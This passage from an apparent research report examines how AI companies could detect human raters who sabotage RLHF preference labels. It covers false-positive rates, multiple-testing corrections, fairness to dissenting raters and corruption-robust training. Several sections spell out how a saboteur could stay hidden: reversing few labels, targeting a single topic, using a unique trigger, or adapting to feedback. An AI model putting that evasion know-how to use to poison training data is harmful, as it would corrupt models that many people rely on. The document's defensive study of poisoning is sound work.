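Repeats are more useful when a rater's agreement has fallen. The company can give the rater tasks they labelled before the fall, so that differences in task difficulty can't explain a change in the labels. It should leave out tasks affected by new guidelines, because their correct labels may have changed. The company has to keep each rater's earlier labels linked to their account, but it doesn't need to monitor how they work. The main cost is paying for labels it already has. For a rater with 300 tasks, 50 repeats would be a sixth of the work.

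## How many innocent raters would be accused

Any test run on thousands of raters will flag some honest ones by chance. If saboteurs are rare, most of the raters it flags may be honest, even when the test is accurate.

### From error rates to accusations

Suppose a project has 10,000 raters, 20 of whom are saboteurs, and the company uses a test with a power of 80%. The test flags 16 of the saboteurs and misses four. The table shows how many of the 9,980 honest raters it also flags.

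| False positive rate | Saboteurs flagged | Honest raters flagged | Share of flagged raters who are saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

If a manager dismissed everyone whom the 1% test flagged, about six honest people would lose their jobs for each saboteur.

The same result follows from odds. Before the test, the odds that a rater is a saboteur are 1 to 499. A flag multiplies these odds by the power divided by the false positive rate. For the 1% test this ratio is 80, so the odds become about 1 to 6. For a flag to make the company 99% certain that a rater is a saboteur, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 62,000.

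The table overstates how well the strictest test performs because it keeps the power at 80%, while in practice a stricter cutoff also misses more saboteurs. If a test's scores follow a normal curve and its power is 80% at the 1% level, its power at the 0.1% level is only 53%. At the 0.1% level, it would flag about 11 saboteurs and 10 honest raters.

The base rate of saboteurs matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. The poisoning experiments suggest that saboteurs could do damage if they made up 0.5% to 5% of raters. At 0.5%, 29% of the people flagged by the 1% test would be saboteurs, and at 5%, 81%. A company can't easily work out the base rate from the number of flags. With no saboteurs, it should expect 100 flags, give or take about 10. With 20 saboteurs, it should expect 116, which is not much more than chance could produce.

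### Half a million pairs

Similarity tests cause more false alarms because they involve far more comparisons. A workforce of 1,000 raters contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. *Summary of Literature Review of Item Exposure, Test Security, and Forensics*, a review for the US Air Force by Waugh, Walion and colleagues (2019), explains that the false positive rate of a similarity index is the share of honest pairs it flags, not the share of honest people. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, an index would flag about 500 pairs even if nobody had colluded. Each rater belongs to 999 pairs, so if the false flags were independent, 63% of raters would be in at least one flagged pair. Both figures assume that every pair shares enough items to test, which would require a common set of items.

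The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The company chooses an acceptable chance of making even one false accusation, such as 5%, and divides it by the number of tests to get a limit. It flags a pair only if the pair's p-value, the chance that an honest pair would look at least as suspicious, is no higher than that limit. For 499,500 pairs, the limit is about one in 10 million. The correction works because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

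The correction reduces the test's power to detect saboteurs. In the earlier example of two raters who share 200 items, it raises the cutoff from 157 matches to 169. Two saboteurs would have to coordinate about 102 labels, up from 64, to have an even chance of reaching the new cutoff.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, accepts some false flags but limits their expected share. It has four steps:

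1. Choose the largest acceptable share of false flags, q, such as 10%.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the smallest p-value a limit of q divided by the number of tests, the next one twice that limit, the one after it three times, and so on.
4. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. Flag that person or pair and all those before it.

Suppose a company tests ten raters with a q of 10%. The six smallest p-values are as follows, and the other four are well above their limits.

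| Position | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 | No |

The last p-value within its limit is in position 5, so the procedure flags five raters, including the one in position 4. A Bonferroni correction with an overall limit of 10% would flag only the first.

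In the project with 10,000 raters and 20 saboteurs, using the test with normally distributed scores, the Bonferroni correction at 5% would catch about two of the saboteurs. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a q of 10% would catch about five and would usually accuse at most one honest rater. The 10% is an average over many uses, so any particular list of suspects may contain a larger share of honest raters.

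Pairs complicate both corrections because each rater belongs to many pairs. An honest rater who happens to match the consensus unusually often will also match most other raters more often than expected. The Bonferroni limit still holds, but false flags tend to come in bunches, so a company that gets one may get many.

The original proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumed independent tests. Statisticians later extended it to some kinds of positive dependence. For any other kind of dependence, they showed that dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m is enough, where m is the number of tests. For 499,500 pairs this sum is 13.7, which makes the first 13 limits stricter than Bonferroni's.

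Neither correction helps when honest raters have a common reason to agree, such as the same misreading of a rule, because this makes their p-values too small even before correction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that stressful working conditions could also push many raters' preferences in the same direction, but this is a hypothesis.

An examiner can allow for innocent agreement by counting matches between people who could not have cooperated, such as candidates at different test sites. Waugh and colleagues consider this too cumbersome for some testing programmes, because it requires a large dataset and a separate baseline for each version of the exam. An AI company would need pairs of raters who had the same training but no contact, and these may be hard to find.

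### Honest raters who do not fit the model

The calculations so far use the nominal false positive rate, which is right only if all honest raters answer as the model assumes. The nominal rate can be far too low. In the real licensing exam described earlier, a test with a nominal rate of 1% flagged 12% of the candidates whom nobody had suspected.

Suppose 5% of the honest raters in the project of 10,000 are dissenters, and the 1% test flags 30% of them. It then flags about 150 dissenters and 95 other honest raters, so only 6% of the people it flags are saboteurs, compared with 14% without dissenters. A stricter cutoff also helps less when there are dissenters. If the 0.1% test still flags 10% of them, it flags about 59 honest raters instead of 10, and 21% of the people it flags are saboteurs instead of 62%.

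Real filters remove many genuine raters. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common methods on two datasets whose creators had marked some people as spammers. One dataset has safety labels from 123 people, 19 of them marked as spammers, who each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The other is an opinion survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them marked. Each method ranked people by reliability, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked first.

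On the survey, no method at any cutoff classified people more accurately than removing nobody, so at least half of the people each method removed were genuine. This was true even though 19% of respondents were spammers, presumably a far higher share than that of saboteurs in AI training. On the safety labels, two of the methods did slightly better than removing nobody, and they worked best when they removed only 2–4% of the raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%, because beyond that the average label drifted away from the average among genuine raters.

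They also found that the spammers who stood out were less random than genuine raters. This may be partly because Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), who introduced the safety dataset in *DICES Dataset*, identified spammers by signs such as very fast work and giving every conversation the same label. Saboteurs may show neither sign, so these results are better evidence about the harm to dissenters than about the chance of catching saboteurs.

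Honest raters look deviant partly because item response models put everyone on a single scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and lets each rater perceive severity in their own way. It measures whether a violation is more likely when a rater gives a higher score, and whether the rater scores violations higher than harmless items. A harsh rater can separate violations from harmless items perfectly, even if a simple agreement score would count many of their ratings as wrong. But the company still has to decide what counts as a violation, using either experts or the other raters. An honest rater who disagrees with that standard will do badly on both measures, as a saboteur would.

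### Inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They report that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped and the mean rating moved by over 13 points.

Their more detailed results suggest a smaller effect. The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. To count flipped verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine the two, since they add up to 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts, or about that share. If so, removing the less consistent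 raters flipped about 11% of verdicts, which is still a large change. Those raters were also more permissive, so removing them makes the labels stricter.

This measure of inconsistency would be a poor way to find saboteurs. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variance of a rater's scores within each theme by the variance expected if the same scores were grouped at random. A saboteur who reversed the scale, giving 20 instead of 80, would have the same ratio as if they had rated honestly. A careful rater could look inconsistent by giving very different scores to a mild prompt and a dangerous prompt on the same theme.

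The ratio also varied continuously from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters to remove, so any cutoff a company chooses will separate honest people who differ only slightly. Inconsistency was common in other data too. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

### Unequal false positive rates

If honest members of one demographic group depart from the expected pattern more often, a test will falsely flag them more often. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 honest raters belong to a group with a false positive rate of 3%, and the rate for everyone else is 1%. The test flags 30 people from the group and 90 others. The group makes up 10% of the raters but receives a quarter of the false accusations. The overall false positive rate is 1.2%, which is close enough to 1% that checking it alone could miss the disparity.

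The evidence from exams is old. *Person-Fit Statistics* (Bracey and Rudner, 1992) describes a 1980 study in which Robert Frary calculated four person-fit statistics for a large sample of American eighth graders. Girls had fewer unusual answer patterns than boys overall. Differences between Black and white students went in both directions, but among low-scoring students, white students made fewer unusual choices.

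Teaching can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Bracey and Rudner also describe, students learned to add positive and negative numbers by one of two methods. The groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but their person-fit statistics did. If two contracting firms train their raters differently, a person-fit test could therefore flag more raters from one firm even if both firms' raters are equally accurate.

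In safety labelling, groups of raters differ in what they consider harmful. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compares ordinary raters' judgments of AI-generated images with those of experts. Latinx raters disagreed with the experts most often about sexual content. Women found several images violent that men and experts did not, and younger raters saw bias that older raters and experts did not. Groups also differed widely on images where the experts were unanimous. This matters for check questions because a company might choose items on which its experts all agree.

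The choice of statistic can change which group looks unusual. Aroyo and colleagues compared how much raters in the safety dataset agreed with others of the same race. By a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. By two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. Only 13 multiracial raters remained after the quality check, so the result for that group may not apply to other workforces.

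Tests for inconsistency may be fairer. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, race, sex and politics explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were. Their main analysis covered only 97 people, though, so it could have missed small differences between groups.

A company can compare false positive rates between groups using raters it has good reason to trust, but it needs their demographic details. Raters may reasonably object to sharing these for a test that could get them fired.

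### What exam programmes do with a flag

Exam programmes usually treat a flag as a reason to investigate further. Waugh and colleagues write that forensic statistics are evidence in most situations, not conclusive proof, and that researchers disagree about whether statistics alone can ever prove that an individual cheated. Programmes typically ask the flagged person to take a different version of the test under closer supervision.

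People tend to do better on a retest, and some groups improve more than others. In one study of job applicants that Waugh and colleagues review, white applicants' scores on job knowledge tests rose by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for Hispanic applicants and 0.08 for Black applicants. A programme that compares first and second scores should allow for both effects.

In January 2024, the programme that runs the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) announced that it was invalidating some scores after finding unusual patterns. The decision affected 832 medical graduates from Nepal whom the programme suspected of cheating, according to MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores*.

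USMLE's *Policies and Procedures Regarding the Validity of Passing Level Scores* (2024) sets out the rules for these candidates. The programme had to email each candidate and explain why it questioned the score. The candidate then had 15 days to choose a free retest or argue that the score was valid. A committee of staff from the exam's sponsoring organisations reviewed the arguments. A candidate who lost could appeal to another committee, which would overturn the decision only if it was clearly contrary to the weight of the evidence. Candidates could not appear in person before either committee. Those who lost their appeal could still take a free retest if they were otherwise eligible.

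Under these rules, an invalid score did not necessarily imply misconduct, which the programme investigated separately. But the programme withdrew scores before candidates could respond. Anyone who missed the 15-day deadline or failed the retest faced a three-year suspension, then a permanent ban if they failed again after it. An honest doctor who had passed years earlier and forgotten some of the material could therefore lose their career.

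One of the doctors, Latika Giri, asked a federal court to restore the scores temporarily. Judge Christopher Cooper refused in February 2024, citing public safety as the overriding concern. In January 2025, he dismissed the discrimination suit that Giri and another doctor, Swechha Shrestha, had brought against the National Board of Medical Examiners. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025), he found that they had waived their claims by signing release forms and had also failed to state valid discrimination claims. The dismissal therefore didn't establish whether either had cheated.

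An AI company can protect the public while putting less of the burden on honest people than a licensing board does, because it can discard suspicious labels and still pay the rater and keep them on the project while it investigates. When a licensing board discards a suspicious score, it harms the person who earned it.

Retests also need a different design for raters than for exam takers. Exam cheats can't show knowledge they don't have, but a saboteur who knows about a retest can pass it by labeling honestly, so the company would have to hide the retest among ordinary tasks.

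Suppose the company retests the 116 raters flagged by the 1% test, using fresh items and a test with the same error rates. If the results are independent, about 13 saboteurs and one honest rater will fail both tests, so 93% of those who fail twice will be saboteurs. But the results are independent only for honest raters who failed the first test through bad luck. A dissenter will probably fail again for the same reason. To distinguish dissenters from saboteurs, the company needs another kind of evidence, such as the raters' explanations for their labels or messages in which raters coordinate their answers.

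### Choosing a response

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which presents a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, used statistics to decide whose work to examine by hand. The warning signs included failed attention checks, very little time on the study, few comments and inconsistent ratings. A flagged rater's data could still be kept if their comments were thoughtful. The purpose was quality control rather than finding saboteurs, but the same approach would give a dissenting rater a chance to be understood.

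The table lists several ways a company could respond to a flagged rater, roughly in order of how much they would harm an innocent person.

| Response | Effect if the rater is innocent | Effect if the rater is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Other people review the rater's labels | The company loses some reviewing time | Reviewers may spot clear reversals but miss wrong labels on close calls |
| Hidden retest | The company pays for extra labels | The rater may fail, unless they recognise the retest or it misses their topic |
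| Lower weight for the rater's labels | The rater's views count for less | The labels do less damage |
| Exclusion of the rater's labels | The rater's views no longer count | The labels do no damage, but the rater may corrupt the next dataset |
| Dismissal | The rater loses income and perhaps future work | The rater can do no more damage, unless they return under another name |

The right weight for a flagged rater's labels depends on how likely the rater is to be a saboteur. Suppose honest raters are right 80% of the time and saboteurs 20%. A rater flagged by the 1% test has a 14% chance of being a saboteur, so their labels have about a 72% chance of being right. Under the log-odds weights from Dawid and Skene's method, each of these labels should count about two-thirds as much as an honest rater's. A rater flagged by the 0.1% test has a 62% chance of being a saboteur, so their labels are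 right only 43% of the time, and the company might as well ignore those labels.

The company can often exclude flagged raters' labels without losing much data, even when most of those raters are honest. If everyone does the same amount of work, removing all 116 raters flagged by the 1% test removes 1.2% of the labels. The main danger is that the removed raters share a view that the model should learn about. The company can reduce this danger by having other people from the same demographic or training group relabel the items.

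Dismissal requires much stronger evidence. If wrongly dismissing an honest rater is nine times as bad as keeping a saboteur, the company should dismiss someone only when it is more than 90% sure that person is a saboteur. None of the tests in the first table comes close to that level of certainty. A company that cares less about its raters could choose a lower threshold, and contractors with little job security may be unable to challenge it.

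Raters who face dismissal should at least learn the reason, have a chance to explain and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Current practice may fall short, since under the internal document Cox obtained, reviewers must keep their suspicions of AI use to themselves. Explaining a flag could help saboteurs avoid detection, but a company can tell raters which labels it questions without revealing how it found them.

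A company can also estimate how reliable its flags are, and how many saboteurs the test misses, by reviewing both the flagged raters and a random sample of the unflagged ones. But if 0.2% of raters are saboteurs, even a sample of 500 unflagged raters would probably contain none.

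## How rater sabotage differs from exam cheating

The examples in the last section used a test that catches 80% of saboteurs. That may be realistic for raters who reverse most of their labels, but a saboteur who reverses only a few can avoid most of the patterns that exam statistics detect. These statistics rely on assumptions about wrongdoing that hold for exam cheats but often fail for saboteurs. An AI company can fix some of these failures because, unlike an examiner, it can decide what each person works on next.

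### Unearned right answers and deliberate wrong ones

An exam cheat wants a high total score, and the more unearned right answers they collect to get it, the more evidence they leave. A saboteur wants particular labels to be wrong and can label everything else honestly. This honest work helps the saboteur keep the job and gives their labels more weight in methods like Dawid and Skene's.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, designed an attack of this kind. Their malicious workers choose answers that do the most damage on a set of target items, taking into account how the system weights workers by reliability. In one dataset, 38 workers had scored the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error rose to 93.69. If this is squared error, which the attack maximises, it corresponds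 to about 10 points on the scale rather than nearly 94. The strongest version of the attack assumes that the attacker can see everyone else's answers, which a rater normally can't.

Exam statistics rely on misconduct affecting enough answers to show up in the whole record. If a rater's sabotage affects too few ratings for that, a company can test small parts of the record separately, but it has to know or guess which parts to test.

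Methods for detecting exam cheating also assume that a departure from the answer key is a mistake. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own views. A rater who exaggerates a view and one who sincerely holds the extreme version of it could submit identical labels. Where no written rule settles which labels are wrong, statistics can't distinguish the two raters, because they differ only in their intentions.

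### Twenty reversed labels out of 2,000

Suppose a rater labels 2,000 pairs and, when honest, matches the consensus on 75% of them. The expected number of matches is 1,500, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 19.4. If the rater reverses 20 labels, about 15 matches become mismatches and about 5 mismatches become matches, so the expected total falls by only 10, about half a standard deviation.

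A test with a 1% false positive rate would flag raters with fewer than about 1,455 matches, and would catch this saboteur about 3.5% of the time. The saboteur would have to reverse about 90 labels to have a 50% chance of being flagged.

If the company knew in advance which 20 pairs the saboteur would target, it could ignore the other 1,980. An honest rater would match the consensus on an average of 15 of the 20, with a standard deviation of 1.9, while the saboteur would match it on an average of 5. The difference is still 10 matches, but that is now about five standard deviations. Flagging anyone with nine or fewer matches would catch 99% of such saboteurs and 0.4% of honest raters.

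In general, if someone reverses k of n labels and would honestly match the consensus with probability p, the drop in standard deviations is

k(2p − 1) / √(n p(1 − p))

Testing too many labels at once weakens the signal. If the company knew only that the 20 pairs were among 200 on a broader subject, the drop would be 1.6 standard deviations and the test would catch 24% of saboteurs.

Low agreement between honest raters makes detection even harder. The online participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. At that rate, a saboteur could reverse about 420 of the 2,000 labels before having an even chance of being flagged, and 20 reversals on known pairs would stand out by only 1.1 standard deviations. Raters would probably agree more often with a consensus of several raters than with a single earlier label, but close calls would still be a problem.

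Disagreement between honest raters may also limit what a saboteur can achieve. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found reinforcement learning from human feedback surprisingly robust to the backdoor attacks it tested, and suggests that a method that tolerates frequent disagreement may also tolerate some poisoned feedback.

### The price of not knowing the topic

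A company rarely knows which topic a saboteur would choose, so it has to test many. Suppose it sorts each rater's 2,000 pairs into 100 topics of 20 pairs, and the saboteur reverses every label in one topic. The table shows the Bonferroni correction for searches of different sizes. In the last row, the company instead searches 10,000 overlapping keywords, each occurring in 20 of a rater's pairs.

| Search | Accepted chance of any false flag | Matches out of 20 that lead to a flag | Saboteurs caught |
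|---|---|---|---|
| One topic, one rater | 1% | 9 or fewer | 99% |
| 100 topics, one rater | 1% | 6 or fewer | 79% |
| 100 topics, 1,000 raters | 5% | 4 or fewer | 41% |
| 10,000 keywords, 1,000 raters | 5% | 2 or fewer | 9% |

It is therefore practical for the company to test a list of 100 topics, but not every possible trigger word. The results also assume that one of the company's topics matches the saboteur's target exactly.

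Training can provide some extra evidence about individual labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training how likely each label is to be wrong. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, a randomly chosen flipped label had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unmodified one about 73% of the time. This is too weak to show that a single label is wrong, but averaging the estimates over a rater's labels on one topic might be more useful. On clean data, the estimates also predicted where an independent reward model disagreed with the label, so they might flag dissenters too.

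### Choosing what the rater sees next

An examiner usually has only the answers candidates gave in the exam, but an AI company can give a rater more tasks on any topic, hidden among ordinary ones. This recovers most of the statistical power lost in the search.

With the same 1,000 raters and 100 topics, the company first applies the loose cutoff of nine or fewer matches out of 20 to every combination of rater and topic. This picks out about 390 honest combinations by chance, along with 99% of the saboteurs. In the second stage, the company gives each of these raters 40 new pairs on the suspicious topic that already have a consensus, and flags anyone with 18 or fewer matches.

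Together, the two stages would catch about 98% of the saboteurs, compared with 41% in the table. The chance of flagging even one honest rater would be about 2%. The extra work comes to about 16,000 labels, less than 1% of the project's two million.

This is much better than an examiner could do with a single set of answers, but it depends on the saboteur reversing every label on the topic. A saboteur who reversed a random half of the labels would fail both stages only about 12% of the time. A rater who sincerely disagreed with the others on the topic would probably fail both, as they would in any retest.

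Random assignment makes collusion harder and also limits a lone saboteur's influence. If 1,000 raters do equal amounts of work, each supplies only about 0.1% of the labels on any topic.

### Pooling raters on one topic

Sometimes each rater labels too few pairs on a topic to be tested individually. If a rater has labelled only three pairs, matching none of them proves little, because 1.6% of honest raters would do the same. The company can instead combine the labels of a group of raters and test them together.

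Suppose 50 raters from one contracting firm have each labelled three pairs about a certain politician, and ten of them reversed all three labels. If all 50 were honest, they would match the consensus of other firms' raters on about 112 of the 150 labels, with a standard deviation of 5.3. This group would match on about 97, which is 2.8 standard deviations lower. A test at the 1% level would detect the problem 69% of the time, but it wouldn't show which raters were responsible.

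Without a suspected group, the company could count how many raters match none of their three pairs. Among 1,000 honest raters, about 16 would do so by chance. If 20 of the 1,000 were saboteurs, the expected number would be 24, about two standard deviations higher. Only about eight of them would be saboteurs, but all 24 would be good candidates for extra tasks on the topic.

Pooling assumes that honest raters' errors are independent, but the shared working conditions discussed in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* could correlate them. A correlation of only 0.02 between any two of the 150 labels would make the variance of the total about four times as large (1 + 149 × 0.02). The standard deviation would double, and the gap would shrink from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.4. The company can partly correct for this by measuring how much honest groups vary on topics where it suspects nothing,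 but those measurements would miss a view that the group shares only about this politician.

### A test that never ends

Exam candidates normally learn their results when they can no longer change their answers, but raters may receive warnings, agreement scores or fewer tasks while they are still working. A saboteur could reverse a few labels, wait, and reverse more if nothing happens. A saboteur who could see their agreement score could reverse labels only when the score was comfortably above the cutoff.

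The power figures above, like the l_z results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, apply only when nobody adapts to the test in this way. A company can make adaptation harder by delaying feedback and changing the topics it tests, but the delay also makes it harder for honest raters to improve or challenge a mistake.

The long record of a continuing job helps the company too. The table shows how many labels the company would need for a 50% chance of flagging a saboteur who reverses a constant share of them, again assuming 75% honest agreement and a 1% false positive rate.

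| Share of labels reversed | Labels needed for an even chance of a flag | Reversed labels by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 410 | 41 |
| 4.5% | 2,000 | 90 |
| 1% | 41,000 | 410 |

A cautious saboteur takes far longer to catch and does more damage in the meantime. If a saboteur cuts the share of labels they reverse by a factor of ten, catching them takes 100 times as many labels, so ten times as many wrong labels get through. At one label a minute, 41,000 labels would take about four months of full-time work, and the company might have trained the model by then.

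### When the damage comes first

A false label can affect how a model responds to many people, whereas a cheat's false exam score misrepresents one person. In the reward models that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training on each label adjusts weights that the model also uses to score every other response. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half of the labels were swapped, so the model relied more on length.

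The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of the harm. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the combined effect of K reversed labels in a simplified form of DPO. If B is the strongest effect of any single reversal and μ measures how similar the directions of the effects can be, from 0 to 1, the combined effect is at most

B √(K + μK(K − 1))

Twenty reversals can push the model at most 4.5 times as hard as the strongest single one if their effects are unrelated, and at most 20 times as hard if their effects all point the same way. The effects are more likely to point the same way when the reversals are on one topic, which makes targeted sabotage more efficient as well as harder to find. A company could try to fix the tests by giving more weight to disagreements on pairs that strongly affect training, but it would need to check whether this works.

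The next table compares the risk of detection with the poisoning shares from earlier experiments. It assumes that the training data has one label per pair, and that extra labels are kept separately to establish a consensus.

| Labels reversed by each saboteur, out of 2,000 | Chance of a flag for each saboteur | Saboteurs needed to corrupt 0.5% of the data | Saboteurs needed to corrupt 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
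| 20 | 3.5% | 50% of raters | Impossible |
| 50 | 15% | 20% | Impossible |
| 90 | 50% | 11% | Impossible |
| 200 | Over 99% | 5% | 50% |

This is fairly reassuring for a large project, because saboteurs who reverse few enough labels to stay hidden would have to make up a large part of the workforce to reach even the lowest of those shares.

Honest labels offer less protection when a saboteur supplies most of the labels on a topic. In the trigger experiments that needed only 0.5% of the data, the attackers reversed every pair that contained the trigger, so no honest labels opposed them. A rater who writes their own prompts could also avoid opposing labels by using a trigger that no one else uses. These prompts might not look suspicious, because, as *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* points out, safety data is expected to contain harmful prompts.

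Specialist subjects are also vulnerable to sabotage. If only four raters are qualified to judge answers about virology, one saboteur could reverse a quarter of those labels. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, reversing 22% halved the difference between two scores. The company would have only three honest specialists to compare the saboteur with, and the saboteur could do the damage before the company had enough evidence to detect it.

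### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Detection can come too late, so a company may prefer to limit how much any rater can affect the model, for example by training it with a method that tolerates some corrupted labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect the data and alter any chosen fraction of it, including the responses. A rater has less power than this, so a guarantee against such an attacker would also cover saboteur raters.

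In their paper on defences, Yang and colleagues compared several methods on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. They reversed 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the greatest potential impact, or to steer the model towards a chosen target. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, so lower numbers are better.

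| Training method | Random reversals | Highest-impact pairs | Chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removing the highest-impact 30% of pairs | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

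The noise correction was best against random errors and worst against the targeted attack. It assumes that every label has the same 30% chance of being wrong and compensates by giving each label more influence, 2.5 times as much at the start of training. Random errors then cancel out on average, but errors an attacker has chosen to reinforce each other do not. A company that prepared only for careless raters could therefore make sabotage more damaging.

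Removing high-impact pairs worked very well when the attacker had chosen those pairs. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the reversed labels along with many honest ones, and did worse than no defence. Adding the penalty fixed this, but with no attack, the penalty moved the model 0.069 away from the clean one. WDPO moved it 0.096 with no attack, almost as far as it did under attack.

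These drawbacks matter because saboteurs are likely to reverse far fewer than 30% of labels. Yang and colleagues found that the combined defence beat ordinary DPO when 20–30% of labels were reversed, but that at smaller shares it could do more harm than the attack. The models they tested were also much simpler than a language model, and distance from the clean model doesn't directly measure response quality.

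Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a similar guarantee for training that collects labels as it goes, one per round. Their method gives uncertain comparisons less weight. Up to constants and smaller terms, the total loss compared with the best possible behaviour is at most

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα)

Here T is the number of rounds, C is the number of reversed labels, d is the number of features in the reward, and κ depends on how choices reflect rewards. The goal of training is to do well in the worst share α of outcomes. The first term is the loss due to limited data, and the second is the loss due to sabotage. Ignoring constants, they are equal when C is √(αT). With 100,000 rounds, this is 316 reversed labels if α is 1, where the goal is the average outcome, but only 71 if α is 0.05. A system designed to avoid rare disasters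 may therefore be more sensitive to a few saboteurs. The proof assumes a simple linear reward, but the method also reduced losses in experiments with four kinds of attack.

### Limiting each rater's influence

Training methods that count corrupted labels don't account for who supplied them. The simplest method that limits each rater directly is a cap on how many labels they can contribute, overall or on one topic. A cap requires more raters and weakens detection. Cutting the maximum from 2,000 labels to 500 would halve the signal from a rater who reverses a constant share of their labels.

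Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate a separate reward function for each rater, then take the median weight for each feature of a response. If nine raters' labels imply a weight of 1 for accuracy and a saboteur's imply −20, the average is −1.1 but the median is still 1. They prove that a single strategic rater can make one existing method without such protection perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case.

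Without further assumptions, any method that gives raters no reason to misreport can provably achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible result with k raters. The median method avoids this by making an extra assumption about the available behaviours and accepting a small remaining incentive to misreport. It also needs a lot of data from each rater. One part of its error bound grows with the number of raters, so keeping that part constant when the number of raters doubles requires four times as many labels from each. A median can also completely ignore a minority's sincere views.

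Differential privacy provides a more general limit. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) aim to keep anyone from learning a rater's preferences from the trained model. They guarantee that changing all of one rater's labels can raise the probability of any training outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The same guarantee also limits sabotage. With ε set to 1, one saboteur could raise the chance of a bad outcome from 1% to at most about 2.7%, plus δ. For ten saboteurs working together, the factor would be about 22,000, so the guarantee would offer no protection.

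The simplest way to get this guarantee is to reverse some labels at random before training. With ε at 1 and 2,000 labels per rater, each label would keep its original value with a probability of only 50.01%, which destroys nearly all the information. Zhang and colleagues instead average each rater's effect on the training and add noise to the result. The error bound for their method falls as raters contribute more labels, whereas the bound for random reversal rises. Their method also beat others with the same kind of guarantee on two language tasks. But a stricter limit still reduces accuracy, since halving ε doubles the error bound.

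Overlap is easier to adopt because it changes only how many people label each pair. Suppose honest raters independently recognise the better response 75% of the time, and a saboteur judges equally well but submits the opposite answer. With one label per pair, replacing an honest rater with the saboteur lowers the chance of a correct label from 75% to 25%. With a majority vote, the chance falls from 84% to 66% for three raters and from 90% to 79% for five. The harm to each pair the saboteur labels therefore shrinks from 50 percentage points with one rater to 19 with three and 11 with five.

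Fang and colleagues propose a related defence for numerical scores. It divides an item's raters into groups, averages the scores within each group and takes the median of those averages. If three raters choose between two options and each rater is a separate group, this is the same as a majority vote.

A company can limit the cost by having several raters label the same pairs mainly where sabotage would do the most harm. If 5% of the pairs are on sensitive topics, collecting three labels for each of those and one for each of the rest adds 10% to the cost. The extra labels also provide the consensus that topic-level tests need. Pairs on other topics would still have only one label each, so they would be less protected against a saboteur.
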